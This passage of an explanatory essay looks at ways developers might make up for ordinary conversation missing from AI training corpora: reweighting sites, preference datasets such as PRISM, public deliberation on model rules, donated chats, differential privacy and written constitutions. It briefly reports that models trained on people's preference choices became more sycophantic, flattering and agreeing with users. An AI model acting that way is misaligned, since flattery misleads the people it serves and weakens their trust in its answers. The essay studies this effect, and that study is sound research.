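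All of this evidence comes from text about AI, synthetic comments, toxic posts or invented data, so it doesn't show whether losing ordinary conversation would make a model behave better or worse. A corpus with fewer quarrels might give a model fewer bad habits to unlearn, but also fewer examples of people apologising, changing their minds or talking a friend out of something foolish. To find out, researchers could give every model in the experiment the same safety training, record how many examples each one needed to reach a given standard, then train them all on unrelated tasks and measure how much of the good behaviour remained.

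## Ways to make up for missing conversation

Developers who suspect that a corpus underrepresents some people can give more weight to the text they have from those people, ask people what they prefer, obtain private conversations with permission, or write down the values a model should follow. Nobody has tested any of these remedies against a measured loss of conversation, so the evidence for them comes from related problems.

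Some parents never post about apprenticeships, and others post milder opinions than they hold. These problems need different remedies. Including parents who don't currently post may do nothing to correct for those who hold back, and adding more guarded posts would only give a false impression of parents' opinions more apparent support.

### Giving scarce sources more weight

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) suggests that developers could use data on crawler refusals to adjust how often they sample each kind of site. The paper doesn't test the idea, but its figures show how it might work. Among sites with politically balanced audiences, 18.5 percent refused OpenAI's crawler, so each token from the remaining 81.5 percent would get a weight of 1/0.815, or 1.23. Tokens from hyperpartisan sites, of which about 7 percent refused, would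 get a weight of about 1.08. In FineWeb's 2025 text, these weights would lower the hyperpartisan share from 31.0 to 28.3 percent, close to the 2020 share of 27.7 percent.

Giving more weight to the sites that remain would take little extra work, since developers already repeat some documents and drop others to raise benchmark scores. But large weights make a corpus depend on a few sites. Among politically neutral news outlets, 58 percent refused access, so each of the others would count about 2.4 times. That works only if the remaining outlets resemble the ones that refused. Popular sites refuse more often than obscure ones, so smaller outlets would probably stand in for larger ones.

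As described earlier, reweighting also can't restore text that is wholly absent or correct insincere posts. If every parent who regrets an apprenticeship now talks about it only on WhatsApp, giving the remaining parenting forums more weight would just amplify the parents who still post there. There is also no record of a person's decision to stop posting, as there is when a site refuses crawlers in its robots.txt file.

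### Asking people what they prefer

Developers can instead recruit people, including some who never post online, to judge answers. Participants see several answers to the same prompt and rate them or pick the best. Developers then use the resulting preference dataset in post-training.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants talk to 21 models and rate the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset that Meta collected through a labelling company. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, whose interviewers question nationally representative samples face to face, and recruited nobody themselves. They had AI models turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with a preferred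 and a rejected reply.

| Dataset | People | Countries | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | Ratings from 8,011 conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20, with 100 people from each | About 500,000 synthetic comparisons |

These datasets are cheap by AI industry standards. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in wages for all 1,500 people. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour.

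PRISM also covers some subjects that people avoid in public. Its organisers asked each participant to hold two conversations about their values and two about something controversial. They collected many conversations on abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict, probably including some with people who would never post about these subjects.

The choice of participants affected which models ranked highest. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small panels choose one model for everybody, and all-male panels tended to choose models that other people liked less. Even the most popular model among Americans would be a person's first choice only 45 percent of the time when shown beside three others.

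Recruiting participants introduces its own selection bias. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking people who do paid tasks online, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. PLURAL's source is less biased in this respect because its interviewers also reach people who would not sign up for online work.

It is less clear whether participants are sincere. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers at home has no neighbours or hostile strangers to worry about, though researchers will see the ratings. A person answering a survey face to face may be more guarded. None of the three teams measured how far people's answers differed from their private views.

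### Choices among near-identical answers

A preference dataset can also miss people's views because none of the answers they were offered was one they liked. Suppose a chatbot generates four replies to the mother's question, and all of them advise her to keep her son in school. A participant who favours the apprenticeship can express a preference only about tone.

To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between AI-generated answers that the researchers had curated to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, people's choices varied widely. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers fell in a narrow range that matched only 41 percent of the participants' scores.

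Drawing more answers from the same models didn't help much. Only 15 percent of sets of four answers included at least one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers instead told a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 percent. They then tried to use each kind of set to train models towards particular values. Models trained on the ordinary sets did little better than chance against the originals, while those trained on the varied sets won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. An AI judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so those percentages don't show how people would have judged the answers.

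This remedy works because the models had already learned about traditional values, but their outputs omitted them by default. If a corpus contains almost nothing from a group, members of that group can still reject a model's poor imitations of them, but the model won't learn how they talk from those choices.

### What models learn from these choices

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model on PLURAL's data for each of five countries. Training brought each model's answers closer to its country's profile on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy. The average gap shrank by 16 percent (Japan) to 28 percent (India). The profiles come from a survey of middle managers, so they may not describe the wider population well. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country about 66 percent of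 the time.

However, the five trained models differed far less than the five countries did. They kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the national profiles, or 30 percent when the researchers trained them on example answers instead of preference pairs. Averages can also hide other failures. Williams and colleagues found that models tuned to resemble particular groups still misrepresented which opinions tend to go together.

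Training on people's choices can also make a model more flattering. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to compare models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the first answer from a Llama model trained on all the PRISM ratings together in 28.5 percent of trials, compared with 22.0 percent for the original Llama. Part of this advantage came from longer answers. The models trained on PRISM also scored half a point higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. A model meant to make up for lost forum talk might therefore contradict people less than a forum would.

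Whether people's choices between answers reward flattery may depend on how researchers collect them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that choices in the English part of Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 15.7 percent. These figures describe the choices, not a model trained on them, but they suggest that asking people to choose doesn't inevitably reward flattery.

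A cheaper option is to have a language model simulate the missing people. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and predicted which of four models that person would prefer. It was right 40 percent of the time after reading the person's own conversations, compared with 25 percent by chance. When it held the conversations in the participant's place, it was right 32 percent of the time, chose different subjects and varied much less than the real participants. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models well, so simulation may be good enough for finding a popular product, but it is a poor way to represent unusual people, who are the most likely to be missing from a corpus.

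### Public deliberation on a model's rules

Members of the public can help write the rules for all of a model's answers instead of judging answers one at a time. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse.

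The researchers sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, then gave each statement a score equal to

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A has 700 members, of whom 95 percent agree with a statement, and group B has 300, of whom 40 percent agree. Overall support is 78.5 percent, but the score is 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The cut-off was about 0.72, so group B's opposition would keep the statement out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score softens majority rule by letting a distinct group block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority scattered across both groups.

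Huang's team then trained one model on the public's rules and an otherwise identical model on the rules Anthropic used at the time. Both did equally well on general knowledge and mathematics, and the model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because its rules stressed impartiality, so it declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to behave in ways that make it less like them, so the rules they choose can't replace a record of their opinions.

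The method also keeps what people agree on and drops their disputes, which were much of what the old forums recorded. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose marking some rules as contested and printing the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. They tested their wider drafting process against sabotage, but only in a computer simulation. The rules stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith.

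In a related project, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked the same answers according to the company's published rules. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, rejected others, and didn't check its final wording with the participants, so the public's role was advisory.

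A much larger consultation isn't necessarily more representative. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 people said what they hoped for and feared from AI. All of them were Claude users who chose to respond to an invitation, so the sample's size doesn't remove selection bias, just as it didn't in the huge Facebook survey on vaccination.

### Donated and paid conversation

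None of these methods collects what the thirty parents in the class WhatsApp group write to one another. A developer could ask them to export the chat, remove names and donate it. This would directly supply some of the missing conversation. It would also make the training data less insincere if the parents are franker with one another than in public, but they may not be, since they all know each other.

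Requiring every member's consent would make the sample selective. If each parent in a group of thirty independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all thirty would agree only about 4 percent of the time. At the same odds, four friends would all agree 66 percent of the time, so a donated corpus would contain too many small groups, and probably too many harmonious ones. The developer could keep only the messages of people who agreed, but even if 27 of the 30 parents did, about a fifth of the exchanges between two people would lose at least one side.

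WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations used in the post-training experiments, shows how donation can work. Its creators gave people free use of a chatbot in return for permission to publish their chats. But it records people talking to a chatbot rather than to each other, and the PRISM paper points out that such collections draw on narrow communities and lean towards coding and other practical tasks.

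Payment might attract people who would never volunteer. In the private Reddit groups described earlier, paying for serious comments made participation somewhat more equal. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, synthetic text equal to 1 percent of the corpus, about 5.5 billion tokens, changed a model's behaviour. If people write 1,500 tokens an hour, which is a guess, that much paid conversation would cost about £33 million at PRISM's rate. Adding a tenth as much text at the end of pretraining also worked, and that amount would cost about £3 million. A large company could afford either sum. But the synthetic text was all about one kind of behaviour, so varied conversation might have a weaker effect. People may also write differently when they are paid to chat than when they have something to tell a friend.

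### Training without exposing the messages

Differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record, and let M be the training procedure. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, adding one record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Developers achieve this by capping how far each record can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise.

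Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model from 2025, used it throughout pretraining with ε = 2, and Google reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee also covered each 1,024-token passage rather than each person. For someone whose messages fill fifty passages, it weakens to ε = 100, which is no real protection. Developers can treat everything one person wrote as a single record, but that requires more noise or data from many more people.

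Differential privacy also works against part of the purpose of collecting private conversations. Limiting each person's influence on the model and adding noise let it learn patterns that many people share while hiding what only a few people wrote. The model might learn how parents usually comfort one another but miss the rare parent whose experience contradicts everyone else's.

Developers can also train on users' own devices, a method called federated learning. Each phone uses its own messages to calculate a change to the model and sends only that change to a central server, which averages the changes from many phones. Google has used this method to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. It could in principle work with encrypted apps, because the messages are readable on the phone. However, phones are far too weak to train a large language model, and the changes they send can reveal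 text unless developers add noise. The other people in a chat would still need to agree.

### Whether collection would spoil the talk

People may speak freely in a group chat because they think nobody outside will read it. If they learn that a developer collects such chats, they may become as careful there as they are in public, and the developer would then get guarded text. This objection is plausible. In the German survey described earlier, public caution and private political messaging were most strongly linked in the former East. If people there lost confidence in the apps, they might have nowhere left to speak frankly.

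When people donate their messages as training data, one option is to collect only messages written before anyone mentioned donation, so the writers can't have adjusted what they wrote. This works best the first time, because once donation is common, people will write with it in mind.

Strong privacy protection removes people's reason to hold back only if they understand and trust it. When Tran and colleagues asked ChatGPT users about sharing their chats, anonymity and the removal of personal details improved the ratings by only a few points. A promise about ε, the privacy parameter in differential privacy, seems unlikely to improve them much more.

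A third reply is that people already tell chatbots about their health and money, even though they doubt that the chats will stay private. This behaviour suggests that many people mind a company's access less than a neighbour's. The evidence is weaker for group chats, because a leak could reach the neighbours too.

The way a developer asks may also matter. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of personalising a chatbot at 74 out of 100 when it used judgments they had deliberately given, and at 53 when it inferred their preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. They were judging personalisation, not training a model for everyone, but the large gap is a reason to prefer occasional voluntary donations to continuous collection. Continuous collection would also do more to discourage frank talk.

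### Writing the values down

A developer can also state the values a model should learn, and so rely less on the web for them. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model revises its answers to fit written principles and then trains on the revisions. In a second stage, an AI judge chooses the answers that better fit the principles, and reinforcement learning uses these choices instead of human preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

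The most prominent example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document of more than 35,000 tokens published in January 2026. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. If supporters of apprenticeships dominate the web, a rule to present both sides fairly could correct a chatbot's default advice without anyone finding the missing opponents. Anthropic's experiments with documents about the constitution, described in the previous section, suggest that such text can change behaviour in situations it doesn't mention. But Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always conform to the constitution.

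Written values can't replace knowledge of people. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because so much of its training text comes from humans. How well a model follows a rule about being tactful with a frightened mother depends on what it has learned about tact, fear, and how frightened people write when they are trying to hide their fear. The rule can't provide examples of these that are missing from the training text.

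Another open question is who chooses the values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list five named authors, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. The web's influence can therefore return through the models that helped draft the document. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers were Catholic clergy. According to a commentary in Lawfare, it is unclear which outsiders may shape the document in future and what it means for the average person.

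Even if the public drafted the rules, someone would have to design the process first. Beltoft and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, since nobody can have authorised the first designers. In the American experiment, Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI and decided which statements to drop as irrelevant. They also set the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.
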